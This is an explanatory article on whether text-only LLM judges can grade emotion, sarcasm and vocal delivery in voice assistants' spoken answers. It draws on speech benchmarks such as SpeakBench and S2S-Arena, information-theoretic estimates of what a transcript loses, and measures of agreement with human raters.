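# Can text-only LLM judges assess emotion, sarcasm and vocal delivery in speech?

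## What does a transcript leave out of a spoken answer?

A voice assistant that answers spoken requests aloud is a speech-to-speech system, and engineers build these systems in one of two ways. In a cascade, or pipeline, a speech recognizer turns the user's speech into text, a large language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it out. An end-to-end system instead uses one model trained to take in sound and produce sound. Cascades are simple to assemble, but the language model receives little information about how the user spoke. *Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists this drawback alongside delay and recognition errors.

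Human listeners are still the reference for evaluating spoken answers, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate or compare the outputs of other systems. Many of these judges accept only text, so a voice assistant's spoken answer must be transcribed before they can grade it. The transcript keeps only part of what was in the sound.

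### One exchange, from recording to score

A request from SpeakBench, a collection of spoken instructions with pairs of spoken replies, shows the usual route. The user asks for the alphabet, recited slowly in the deep voice of a film-trailer narrator, and two assistants answer. Chandra and colleagues graded such pairs with a text-only judge in these steps:

1. The evaluators start from recordings of both replies.
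2. Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer from OpenAI, converts each recording into a transcript.
3. A script puts the user's request and both transcripts into a prompt, together with grading instructions. These cover the content, how natural the voice sounds, and whether the tone of voice does what the user wanted. Because the model receives only transcripts, the prompt allows it a "best guess" on each point.
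4. The model returns one label per criterion, and a fixed rule combines the labels into an overall verdict.

The first assistant recited the letters in a deep, human-sounding voice and offered further help. The second, in a robotic voice, read out something like a stage direction, recited the letters and ended with a joke in the style of a trailer. The human rater found the content of both acceptable and preferred the first. The text-only judge picked the second. That choice is understandable because the joke and the stage direction were the only trailer-like elements in the transcript. A judge that received the audio made the same mistake, so access to the sound does not guarantee the right verdict.

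That case turns on a distinction between three aspects of a spoken answer:

- Content is the words and what they mean. An assistant that gives the wrong departure time for a train fails on content, however pleasant its voice.
- Voice quality here means how natural, clear and free of defects a voice sounds. A navigation system that mangles a street name has poor voice quality, and so does a phone line with an echo. (Phoneticians also use the term for breathy or creaky voice.)
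- Paralinguistic cues are what a voice conveys beyond the words: emotion, sarcasm, emphasis, pace, laughter, sighs. A friend who sighs and then says "fine" has conveyed something that the word "fine" does not contain.

Speakers convey many paralinguistic cues through prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech. Rising pitch can turn "you're leaving" into a question. In "I didn't say he broke it", stressing "I" implies that somebody else said it, while stressing "he" implies that somebody else broke it. Voice quality and paralinguistic cues together make up the delivery of an answer, as opposed to its content.

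### What speech recognition discards

An ordinary transcript is a string of words and punctuation marks. It omits pitch and loudness, and it indicates timing only through the order of the words.

Punctuation can preserve a little of a speaker's delivery. A question mark preserves the rising pitch of a question, and a comma may stand for a pause. Even this depends on the speech recognizer. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), who introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, observed that many existing systems removed exclamation points, commas and question marks because these are hard to predict from sound alone. They trained Whisper on transcripts from the internet with the punctuation left in. But an exclamation mark only hints at force, and it can mark either delight or fury. Word choice often preserves more, because someone who says "I'm thrilled"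 or "this is useless" has put the feeling into the text.

Writing can record hesitations, laughter and sighs, but speech recognizers mostly leave them out, and the standard way of scoring recognizers gives developers no reason to include them. The usual measure is word error rate, which counts the differences between a recognizer's output and a reference transcript. Before counting, Radford and colleagues ran the English texts through a program that deletes "hmm", "mm", "uh", "um" and anything in brackets or parentheses, to avoid penalizing harmless differences of style. Under this rule, a recognizer that drops every "um" and every bracketed laugh scores the same as one that keeps them.

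In practice, automatic transcripts can lose most filler words. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (Kumar, Mishra and Lone, 2026) found that only 7% of its Whisper transcripts contained any filler word, even though researchers had collected the video interviews specifically to study hesitancy. *UMAI* (Kim, 2026) found that a newer recognizer, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, transcribed only 22.9% of the instances of "uh" and "um" in a set where one speaker reads conversational transcripts aloud, and 6.6% in recordings of real meetings.

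Kim also found that at most of the places where a speaker had said "uh" or "um", the filler ranked second or third among the recognizer's candidates for the next piece of text, and the word after it usually ranked first. The recognizer had therefore detected the hesitation but left it out of the transcript. An add-on that reads the recognizer's internal states recovered most of the missing fillers, raising the share captured in the meeting recordings to 74%. The same approach failed on other kinds of stumble. The recognizer tends to complete words that the speaker cut off and to collapse repetitions, so "the, the pap-, the paper" is likely to be transcribed as "the paper".

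Whisper can attach timestamps to stretches of text, and Kumar and colleagues used the gaps between them to locate hesitations that were missing from the transcript. A judge that receives only the text doesn't have these timestamps.

Transcripts can include some of these details. The transcription guidelines in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition project covering more than 1,600 languages, required special tags for laughter, hesitations and false starts. In *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) retrained Whisper on transcripts that spelled out each hesitation. Its word error rate was 5.5%, compared with 6.2% when it was trained on transcripts without hesitations. Such transcripts would still leave a good deal out, because a tag for laughter does not distinguish a nervous laugh from a mocking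 one, and no tag in common use records that a voice went flat.

### The same words, two different replies

A user who tells an assistant "I really love this place!" may be sincere or sarcastic, and the transcript is the same either way. If the user is sincere, a good reply shares the enthusiasm and perhaps offers to save the restaurant for next time. If the user is being sarcastic after a forty-minute wait for a table, that reply is grating, and a better one sympathizes and offers to look for somewhere else.

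Researchers now build test sets from pairs of utterances that use the same words but differ in tone. In an example from *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a user tells the assistant that it has outdone itself with its answers. The assistant should thank the user if the remark is sincere, but apologize and ask what went wrong if it is sarcastic. *Aligning Paralinguistic Understanding and Generation in Speech LLMs via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I got 80% on my test", which may call for congratulation or comfort depending on the tone.

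A judge without the sound cannot do well on such pairs, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, define a test item as two recordings of the same words, *A*⁰ and *A*¹, with two replies, *R*⁰ and *R*¹, each of which suits one recording. The judge gets one recording at a time and has to choose a reply. A judge that receives only the transcript gets identical input both times. Say it chooses *R*⁰ with probability *p*. It is then right with probability *p* on the first recording and 1 − *p* on the second, and the average is

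(*p* + (1 − *p*)) / 2 = 1/2,

whatever the value of *p*. A more capable language model does not help, because the missing fact is nowhere in its input.

The argument applies only when neither the words nor the surrounding conversation reveals the tone. Yang and colleagues had to discard sentences whose wording revealed how the speaker felt. In ordinary conversation, the user might well have complained about the wait a moment earlier, and a transcript would include that complaint.

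### Two judging tasks

For the film-trailer request, a judge has to assess how the assistant's reply sounds, but the transcript leaves out the recording of the assistant. The remark about the restaurant requires the judge to assess whether the reply suits the way the user spoke, so the missing evidence is the recording of the user. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of spoken dialogue, similarly distinguishes paralinguistic generation (producing the right tone) from paralinguistic comprehension (interpreting the user's tone).

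Text can make up for missing audio much more easily when the judge is assessing a written reply to speech than when it is assessing a spoken answer. Kim and colleagues at Meta used GPT-4o to judge written replies to spoken remarks, giving it the transcript of each remark and the user's true emotion from the dataset. A single word such as "sad" was enough to determine which kind of reply was appropriate, and human raters using the same guidelines agreed with the judge 82% of the time. Outside a labelled dataset, someone has to identify the emotion from the recording and may get it wrong.

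A single word can't adequately describe how a reply sounds. A judge told only that an assistant's voice was "cheerful" can't know whether the cheerfulness was natural, excessive or interrupted by a glitch. The judge also needs information about both the user's recording and the assistant's to catch problems such as sympathetic words spoken in a chirpy voice.

### How developers grade voice assistants

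Grading the words alone has been common. In VoiceBench, an early general test of voice assistants, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini score answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 5. They scored the text each assistant produced directly, rather than a transcript of its speech, because they were evaluating content and some assistants could not speak. This keeps errors in transcribing the reply from affecting the score, but the score also ignores how the reply sounds.

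Judging only the transcript also affects which designs look good. On spoken requests, a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o scored 87.2 overall, against 86.4 for the end-to-end GPT-4o-Audio. Those scores could hardly reflect the main thing an end-to-end model might do better, which is to pick up the user's tone and answer in a fitting voice. Yang and colleagues found the same limit in four other benchmarks, StyleTalk, VoxDialogue, SD-Eval and ADU-Bench, which vary how the user speaks but evaluate only the text of the reply.

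More recent practice is mixed. For their own benchmark, Yang and colleagues run separate programs over the user's and the assistant's recordings to extract a transcript, labels for emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and a short description of the tone. A text model then scores the match from 1 to 5. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) drops transcription and assesses the audio directly. *MTVA-Bench* (2026) measures only the language model between the recognizer and the speech output of a cascade. Leaving out the voice seems fair in that case, since the language model never produces one.

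These practices correspond to three kinds of judge:

- A transcript judge is an LLM judge that receives only the written words.
- A text model with an audio description receives the words plus a written record of measured or classified properties of the sound. In TRACE, the system that Chandra and colleagues built, one such record gives a reply's mean pitch as 139 hertz, its speed as 170 words per minute, its emotion as neutral and its overall audio quality as 4.3 out of 5.
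- An audio judge is an audio language model, meaning one that accepts sound as well as text, and it receives the recording itself. Some research groups prompt a general-purpose model for this. Others, as *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes, train a specialized judge on human preferences.

### Measuring agreement with human raters

Most studies that test these judges against each other use pairwise comparison, in which the judge and a human rater each pick the better of two replies to the same request. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree.

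Whether an accuracy is good depends on the number of labels. The chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing, is 50% when the judge must name a winner and 33% when it may also declare a tie. Chandra and colleagues use typed ties, which specify whether both replies are good or both are bad, so there are four labels and the chance level is 25%.

Chance accuracy can be far too low a baseline for a judge. When raters compared the paralinguistic side of 497 SpeakBench pairs, they labelled 383 of them "both bad". A program that always gave this most common label, without any input, would be 77% accurate. This accuracy is called the constant-answer baseline.

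Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this empty kind. It is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by luck, given how often each rater uses each label. For the program that always prints "both bad", both quantities are 0.77 and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and by a customary scale values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement.

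## How much emotion and sarcasm can be read from the words alone?

A transcript judge averages only 50% accuracy on pairs of utterances that have the same words but call for opposite verdicts, but that figure depends on the test being balanced. Suppose nine in ten people who say "I really love this place!" mean it. A judge that always labels the sentence sincere will be right 90% of the time, though it will miss every sarcastic use. The best a transcript judge can do for any given wording is choose its most common meaning, so its accuracy depends on how common that meaning is.

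Information theorists call the general form of this limit the data-processing inequality: processing a signal cannot add information about where the signal came from. Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, use it to argue that features extracted from a recording hold no more information than the recording itself. The same reasoning covers a judge. Let *Y* be the speaker's tone, *A* the recording, *T* the transcript and *V* the verdict. A speech recognizer computes *T* from *A*, and the judge computes *V* from *T*, so

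MI(*Y*; *A*) ≥ MI(*Y*; *T*) ≥ MI(*Y*; *V*),

where MI stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

### Sarcasm and emotion, measured in bits

The inequality gives no amounts. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated them for English speech. They define mutual information in the standard way:

MI(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*).

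Here *X* is the input, either text or audio, and *Y* is the label. The entropy H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the input, and H(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits. A label that is equally likely to be "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic" has an entropy of 1 bit.

The label frequencies give H(*Y*). To estimate H(*Y* | *X*), the researchers trained a classifier to output a probability for each label, ran it on examples outside its training data, and averaged −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. This average is near 0 for a classifier that is confident and correct, and about H(*Y*) for one that has learned only the label frequencies. H(*Y*) minus the average estimates how much information the input contains about the label.

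The researchers used four sizes of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, for text. For audio, they used the speech model wav2vec 2.0 and four sizes of Whisper, without the part of Whisper that writes out words. The sarcasm data came from MUStARD, a set of 690 lines from television sitcoms, half of them sarcastic. The emotion data came from MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech with ten emotion categories. The researchers also used these podcasts to build a test of whether a sentence is a question, after deleting the question marks.

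The audio carried more than ten times as much information as the text about both sarcasm and emotion. For questions the ratio was only 2.4, as expected, since English word order usually marks a question even without rising pitch. The audio estimate exceeded the text estimate by 0.20 bits for sarcasm, 0.46 for emotion and 0.38 for questions, a difference the researchers attribute mostly to prosody. The figure is larger for emotion than for sarcasm mainly because a ten-way label has more uncertainty to remove. The audio resolved about the same share of the total uncertainty for each, 22% for sarcasm and 20% for emotion.

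The sarcasm label holds 1 bit of information. The audio supplied about 0.22 bits, of which 0.20 were available only from the sound, leaving about 0.02 bits for the text. For a guesser who is equally unsure about every line, 0.02 bits corresponds to about 58% accuracy and 0.22 bits to about 77%. Guessing from the text of a sitcom line was therefore only slightly better than a coin toss, and even the audio left most of the uncertainty in place.

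No single acoustic feature reliably marks sarcasm. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured 66 acoustic features in MUStARD++, a set of 1,202 sitcom clips. Peak loudness best separated sarcastic lines from the rest, but the two averages differed by less than half a standard deviation. The sarcastic lines also tended to be lower in pitch and longer. In Chinese stand-up comedy, the strongest marker was the total length of the pauses.

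### Why 0.02 bits is not a ceiling

The estimate measures how much GPT-2 could extract from one sentence. A classifier's average loss cannot, in expectation, fall below the true remaining uncertainty, so a weak classifier makes the input look less informative than it is. Yadavalli and colleagues acknowledge that larger text models might find more in the words. The training set also had only 690 lines, and a small model is unlikely to learn what people usually mean by a phrase from so few examples.

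The audio estimate has the same weakness, so the 0.20 bits for prosody is a difference between two underestimates and could be too high or too low. But the researchers picked their best training runs by the loss on the test data, which slightly inflates both estimates. Any audience laughter left in the MUStARD sitcom recordings would also count towards the audio, although it isn't part of the speaker's voice. Chen and colleagues filtered their clips because laughter and background noise introduced spurious cues. So the ten-to-one ratio is fragile. If a better model found 0.1 bits in the text, the ratio would drop to about two to one.

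A newer text model doesn't seem to do much better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom lines, though. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Gao et al., 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 8B on MUStARD++ using F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. A perfect score is 100, and guessing would score about 50 on this data. Llama scored 51.2 with instructions alone and 58.3 after further training on labelled lines. The test set has only 181 lines, so a difference of a few points could be luck.

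The same study also gave a single model, Qwen2.5-Omni, either the text, the audio or both. It scored 53.9 from the text, 58.6 from the audio and 61.8 from the two together. Adding audio to the text helped the model catch 23 sarcastic lines that it had previously taken as sincere, presumably because their wording alone didn't reveal the sarcasm. The audio corrected only one sincere line that the model had called sarcastic, and it led the model to mislabel 11 other sincere lines as sarcastic.

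In other material, sarcasm is much easier to detect from the words alone. In *MuSaG*, Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) collected 214 statements from four German satire shows and had people label them from the video with sound. Qwen3-8B, an open text model about the same size as Llama 3 8B, scored 83.3 from the transcripts. In one of the sarcastic statements, the speaker asks what "as a rule" is supposed to mean, and whether it applies only when the sun is in conjunction with Jupiter. The wording is enough to show that the question isn't sincere. The statements average 23 words, which leaves room for exaggeration and absurdity. The researchers had also looked for segments that seemed either likely to be sarcastic or clearly not.

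These results can be compared with the sitcom estimate by converting them to bits. An error rate of about one in six leaves at most 0.65 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no label, compared with 0.99 bits in this set without the transcript. The German transcripts therefore contained at least a third of a bit of information about sarcasm, more than the sitcom audio supplied. How much sarcasm can be read from a transcript depends heavily on the speaker and how the line was written, so a single percentage for "sarcasm from text" would mean very little.

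### Words give pleasantness more reliably than energy

Results for emotion vary just as widely. IEMOCAP, a standard test set, contains about 12 hours of scripted and improvised two-person scenes performed by ten actors. *LLM supervised Pre-training for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2025) reports that a text classifier outscored an audio classifier on these scenes, and by a wider margin on MELD, another dialogue dataset. The table shows these results alongside those for sarcasm. All scores are F1, but the rows use different models and labels, so scores are comparable only within a row.

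| Material and label | Source | Text | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sitcoms, sarcasm | Li, Gao and colleagues | 53.9 | 58.6 | 61.8 |
| Chinese stand-up, sarcasm | Li, Gao and colleagues | 58.4 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| German satire, sarcasm (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Scott and colleagues | 81.7 | 67.0 | 86.9 |
| IEMOCAP, four emotions | *LLM supervised Pre-training* | 83.9 | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| MELD, emotion | *LLM supervised Pre-training* | 65.2 | 49.3 | 66.0 |

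In four of the five rows, text beat audio. By the data-processing inequality, a transcript can't be more informative than the recording it came from, because the recording also contains the words. These rows therefore show that the audio models didn't use all the information in the sound, perhaps including some of the words, but not that the voice carried no extra information.

The IEMOCAP scores are still hard to reconcile with the podcast estimate, in which text carried less than a tenth of what audio did. Part of the reason is probably that actors in a scene about a quarrel have lines about the quarrel, whereas people on podcasts can sound tense or amused while discussing almost anything. The labels also differ, with four emotions in one case and ten in the other.

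How much the words reveal also depends on which aspect of emotion is being judged. Psychologists often describe emotion on continuous scales such as valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). In *Beyond Text*, Hu and Choi (2026) had language models rate lines from IEMOCAP on these scales and measured their agreement with human ratings, using a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 mini reached 0.66 to 0.67 for valence but only 0.34 to 0.39 for arousal. Llama models that Hu and Choi trained on the dataset reached up to 0.78 for valence and 0.48 for arousal. An earlier system trained on the audio itself had reached 0.74 for arousal.

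The language models scored low on arousal even though the prompts described each line's volume, pitch and speed in words like "high" or "very low". When Hu and Choi removed these descriptions from a related task, naming one of six emotions, the smaller models lost about 3.5 points and the largest lost little, so most of the models' performance came from the dialogue. On the same task, the trained Llama models scored 72 to 73, compared with 58 to 60 for GPT-5 mini. Hu and Choi attribute this gap to training on this dataset, not to model size.

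In these tests, the GPT models labeled between 47% and 75% of angry lines as frustrated, depending on the model and prompt. This error is especially relevant to grading voice assistants, because an angry customer and a frustrated one may use the same words about a late parcel, and the difference is often in how forcefully they say them.

People also seem to have trouble judging arousal from words alone. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) compared raters who read transcripts with raters who watched video. The transcript raters agreed more than the video raters on sentiment, but less on arousal. In IEMOCAP, people agree more on valence than on arousal, so noisy labels may explain some of the models' trouble with arousal. The acoustic system's score of 0.74 suggests that noise is not the only cause.

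### What earlier dialogue adds

Yadavalli and colleagues present their single-sentence setting as an important caveat. Real conversations rarely consist of one sentence, and Yadavalli and colleagues expect the surrounding discourse to add a good deal of information about sarcasm and emotion.

Li, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Revise, Reason, and Recognize*, measured how preceding dialogue affected Llama-2's emotion recognition on automatic transcripts from IEMOCAP. Choosing among four emotions, where guessing would give 25%, the model was right 49.7% of the time on isolated sentences, 54.4% with the five preceding sentences and 62.5% with the preceding 25. The prompts also included a little information about each voice, but they did so at every setting, so the rise of nearly 13 points came from the dialogue. Llama-2 is now an old model, and it was sensitive to prompt wording. In a simpler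 version of the test, replacing "Predict" with "Select" in the instructions lowered its score by more than three points.

Scott and colleagues saw the opposite when they gave Qwen3-8B up to 15 seconds of additional context around each German statement and marked which statement to classify. Its score fell from 83.3 to 45.6, slightly below chance. The best audio and video models also fell to about chance. Scott and colleagues suspect that the models confused the target statement with its surroundings. In a satire show, the neighbouring sentence is often sarcastic, so a model that confuses the two will often misclassify the target.

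Additional text cannot reduce the information available, because a judge could always ignore it, so the German result reflects a failure to use context. Including earlier turns raises the limit on what a transcript judge could infer, but whether a particular judge gets any closer to that limit has to be tested. An earlier complaint about the wait can reveal that "I really love this place!" is sarcastic, but it could also lead a judge to read sarcasm into a sincere thank-you once the table is ready.

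### People who read and people who listen

Human readers are a useful standard for a transcript judge because both have the same evidence. On the 155 German statements whose labels were unanimous, Scott and colleagues found that people scored 86.1 when they read the transcript, 87.9 when they listened and 68.6 when they watched without sound. Qwen3-8B matched the readers, scoring 87.8 on the same statements. The small gap between reading and listening fits the earlier point that most of the sarcasm in satire is in the wording.

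In experiments cited by Chen and colleagues, listeners recognized sarcasm from prosody alone, sometimes from the opening of an utterance, before any word gave it away.

Five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) suggest that people overestimate how well they communicate by e-mail because they find it hard to step outside their own perspective. They read their sentences in the tone they intended, and tend to misjudge how much of that tone reaches the reader. Someone who writes test sentences for a voice assistant knows which lines are sarcastic, and could easily overestimate how obvious the sarcasm is in the transcript.

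Hearing replies instead of reading them can change which ones people prefer, even when the voice is nearly expressionless. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had a speech program read 100 pairs of chatbot replies in one neutral voice, and checked the recordings for mispronunciations and other flaws. One group read the replies and another listened to them, with about nine ratings per reply in each group. The two groups preferred the same reply in 53 of the 100 pairs, close to what chance would give.

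Some of that disagreement is noise. Individual raters were inconsistent in both groups, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear favourite. But a statistical model that let the effect of listening vary from prompt to prompt fitted the ratings significantly better than one that did not, so the medium seems to have mattered for some prompts. Longer replies, for example, got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was weaker among listeners. A transcript judge that imitated human readers perfectly could therefore disagree with human listeners about which spoken answer is better, even when no emotion or sarcasm is involved.

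### A likely emotion and an expressed one

In all the better results in this section, a model infers from the words, and perhaps the conversation so far, what a speaker in that position probably feels. Verifying that a particular recording expressed the feeling is a different task, and the transcript can only indicate how likely that is.

Text predicts a fair amount about how speech will sound. Wolf and colleagues trained language models to predict the loudness, timing, pauses and pitch of individual words in a large set of English audiobooks. They found that prosody and text overlap heavily, although the text never fully determined the prosody. *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context* (2025) used windows of one to ten words to trace where the overlap comes from, and found that for most features it extended over the previous three to eight words and the next one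 or two. A model can therefore make a decent guess at which word a reader will stress.

Audiobooks are a favourable case because the narrator works from the same text the model is given. A customer speaking in a restaurant, by contrast, has reasons for sounding the way they do that aren't in the transcript. Even a good prediction of typical prosody only describes how a sentence is usually said, and a grader often needs to know whether this speaker said it differently.

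Judging emotion from a transcript and judging how the speaker sounded can require different labels. *SEER* (2025) tests whether language models can find the evidence of emotion in a passage, including transcripts from MSP-Podcast and another speech collection. It uses new labels based on the text, because the original ones came from audio or video and might not reflect anything in the words. A model can do well against the text-based labels and still be wrong about how the person sounded.

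Models' explanations do not reliably separate evidence from inference. When Li, Gong and colleagues asked Llama-2 to explain its choices from text alone, it often described the speaker's tone of voice, although it had received no audio. It was also slightly less accurate than when the prompt asked for no explanation. A judge that sees only a transcript and writes "the speaker sounds warm and reassuring" may be describing only the words.

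How much this matters depends on what the judge has to assess. Inferring emotion from the words can work well for judging whether a reply suits the user. A user who has just reported a third failed delivery is probably annoyed, and a reply that allows for annoyance is usually a good one even if this user was laughing about it. Inference is much less useful for judging how the assistant's own voice sounds. Suppose an assistant's tone matches its words in 95 of 100 answers, and in the other five it apologizes in a chirpy voice. A judge that infers the tone from the words will be right 95 times but miss all five answers the developer wanted to find. A counterfactual audit, which keeps the words fixed and changes only the delivery, would expose this, since the judge would have to give the chirpy apology and the sincere one the same score.

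## Why can a transcript judge still agree with human preferences?

On SpeakBench and S2S-Arena, two datasets designed to measure vocal delivery, Chandra and colleagues found that a transcript judge agreed with human listeners at least as often as an audio judge did. This is unexpected because a transcript judge has no access to delivery. Both judges used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the human preferences came from the research teams that had created the datasets.

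| Judge | SpeakBench | S2S-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Audio judge | 51.4% | 78.6% |
| Transcript judge | 59.8% | 78.8% |

The difference on S2S-Arena is about one pair of replies, so the two judges were effectively level. On SpeakBench, the transcript judge matched the human label on about 40 more of the roughly 500 pairs than the other judge did. Chandra and colleagues call the original labels "hackable" and conclude that the labels give too much weight to content. That probably explains most of the result, but the judges' instructions also differed.

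### What the two datasets test

Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, created SpeakBench to test whether assistants can deliver speech in a requested way. A speech program reads out its 82 instructions, which fall into four groups:

- 28 concern pace, pitch or volume, such as a countdown that starts slowly and speeds up.
- 19 concern style or emotion, such as a bedtime story in a whisper.
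- 19 call for other sounds, such as whistling a tune.
- 16 concern accent or pronunciation, such as saying "ma" in each of the Mandarin tones.

Each SpeakBench instruction specifies in words how the reply should be delivered, so the user's own tone hardly matters. The benchmark therefore tests how the reply sounds, not whether it suits the way the user spoke. Thirteen systems, including end-to-end models and cascades, answered the instructions. Four annotators then made 508 comparisons between randomly chosen replies to the same instruction, picking the better one or declaring a tie. Chandra and colleagues used 497 of these pairs, excluding those the original study had used as examples in its prompts.

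S2S-Arena covers both judging tasks. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *S2S-Arena*, prepared 154 spoken prompts, 60 of them recorded by people and the rest synthetic, for 21 tasks in education, companionship, entertainment and medical advice. The prompts have four levels:

- The words are enough. A user with a headache asks what could be causing it.
- The assistant has to notice how the user sounds. A child asks how to plan a rainy day, and the suggestions should suit a child.
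- The assistant has to control its own voice. It recites a tongue twister at three speeds.
- The assistant has to do both. A happy speaker asks for a translation into Chinese, and the translation should sound happy too.

Twenty-two native Mandarin speakers with good English made about 400 comparisons and had to pick a winner each time. A tenth of the pairs were rated by two people, who agreed 83.7% of the time. That sample is small, but it suggests that the transcript judge's 78.8% agreement with human raters was not far below what a second human listener would have reached.

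### Content often decides an overall preference

An overall preference combines several judgments, and the rater decides how much each one counts. If one assistant answers the question and the other misunderstands it, most people will choose the first even if its voice is a little flat, so a judge that reads only the transcript can predict that choice.

The systems in S2S-Arena seem to have differed a lot in what they said. Jiang and colleagues found that 47.1% of the failures to follow instructions happened because the system had not understood the instruction, which usually shows in the words of the reply. The longer reply also won 63% of the comparisons, and a judge can see length in a transcript.

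Even failures of delivery can show up in a transcript. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's voice model scored poorly on entertainment tasks because it refused to attempt things it could not do. A refusal to sing is as obvious in a transcript as in a recording, and so is a stage direction that the assistant reads aloud instead of following.

Newer comparisons suggest that content matters most once the voices are good enough. *Voice Showdown* (Gu, Gosai and Siegel, 2026) describes a service run by the data company Scale AI, where users hear two spoken answers to their own question, choose one and tag the reason. When the best-performing voices lost, it was usually because the model had misheard the user or given an incomplete answer, and less often because of how it sounded.

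Voice still had a large effect in the same service. For one model, the most popular voice won 30 percentage points more often than the least popular, although the same model wrote the answers for both. In a separate comparison of voice agents, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the most preferred agents tended to respond quickly and sound more natural, and that the agent people liked best did not complete the most tasks. A transcript judge will therefore predict preferences best when some of the competing systems give much better answers than others, and worst when all the answers are adequate.

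### Forced winners and unexplained ties

Voters in S2S-Arena had to pick a winner even when neither reply was good or both were equally good. One sample request on the voting page, FreedomIntelligence's *Speech-to-Speech Model Comparison*, is to repeat a sentence at the user's speed and then very slowly. The page gives identical descriptions of the replies from ChatGPT-4o and a system called FunAudioLLM, saying that both got the words right but only partly followed the speed instruction. A voter who agreed with those descriptions would still have had to pick one.

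Chandra and colleagues argue that forced choices of this kind make one option look better when neither is. When they had the 314 English pairs rated again with ties allowed, only 113 had an overall winner. The original labels had named a winner in the other 201 pairs too.

These forced choices were not random, though. Suppose the original raters had flipped a coin on all 201 pairs. A judge that was right about every one of the remaining 113 would then have scored, on average,

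(113 + ½ × 201) / 314 ≈ 68%.

The transcript judge scored 78.8%, so people must have had fairly consistent preferences between replies that the new rater called equally good or equally bad, and the judge could often predict those preferences from the words. When both assistants miss the user's tone, people probably prefer the better-worded reply. The label "first reply wins" is then accurate as a comparison, but it doesn't show that the winner was unacceptable.

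SpeakBench allowed ties, but a tie could mean that both replies were excellent or that both were terrible. If two assistants produce sensible words in dreadful voices, a transcript judge may declare a tie because the words are good in both replies, and a human rater may declare a tie because both voices are dreadful. This counts as agreement even though they reached opposite conclusions about quality.

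### The judges had different instructions

For this comparison, Chandra and colleagues gave the two judges different instructions as well as different inputs. They told the audio judge to follow a set procedure, to assess the words and the requested delivery, and not to reward a reply for describing a tone without producing it. They told the transcript judge to assess the words and the overall user experience. Only the audio judge was told to use ties "sparingly".

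The instruction about ties could have mattered a great deal on SpeakBench. The published agreement figures suggest that the original raters called about 180 of the 497 pairs ties, so a judge that never declared a tie could have been right on at most 64% of the pairs. Chandra and colleagues do not report how often each judge declared a tie, so it is unclear how much of the 8-point gap the instruction explains. When they later gave both judges the same instructions and scored them against new labels, the gap in overall accuracy on SpeakBench was under two points.

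If anything, the same instruction should have helped the audio judge on S2S-Arena, because none of the original labels were ties. But the audio judge still did no better than the transcript judge. These results are good evidence that a judge can match the labels without hearing the audio, but they only weakly suggest that hearing it makes a judge worse.

### Rating each aspect before the whole

Chandra and colleagues replaced the original labels using a protocol they call Human Chain-of-Thought, or HCoT. The rater listens to a pair of replies and labels content, voice quality and paralinguistics separately before giving an overall label. The procedure for each label is the same:

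1. Decide whether the first reply is acceptable.
2. Decide whether the second reply is acceptable.
3. If only one is acceptable, name it the winner.
4. If neither is acceptable, label the pair "both bad".
5. If both are acceptable, compare them, and either name a winner or label the pair "both good".

With these typed ties, a reply cannot win just by being less bad than the other.

In one S2S-Arena pair, the assistants had to respond to the user's tone of voice. The rater labelled content "both good", meaning both replies were acceptable and neither was clearly better, and preferred the first reply on voice quality. The rater labelled paralinguistics "both bad" because neither reply handled the user's emotion acceptably, and gave the pair the same label overall.

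Under the original S2S-Arena rules, a rater would have had to pick a winner for this pair and might have chosen the first reply for its better voice. Under the SpeakBench rules, the rater could have called it a tie, the same label used for two excellent replies. The transcript judge guessed that both replies were delivered well and chose the first as the overall winner.

Telecommunications engineers have long rated speech on separate scales. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets standards for telephone networks, publishes P.835, a method for testing noise suppression. Listeners rate the speech, the background noise and the overall quality separately, because a program that removes noise may also damage the voice, and a single score would not separate the two effects. Chandra and colleagues apply the same idea to assistants, although ITU tests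 normally average the scores of many listeners.

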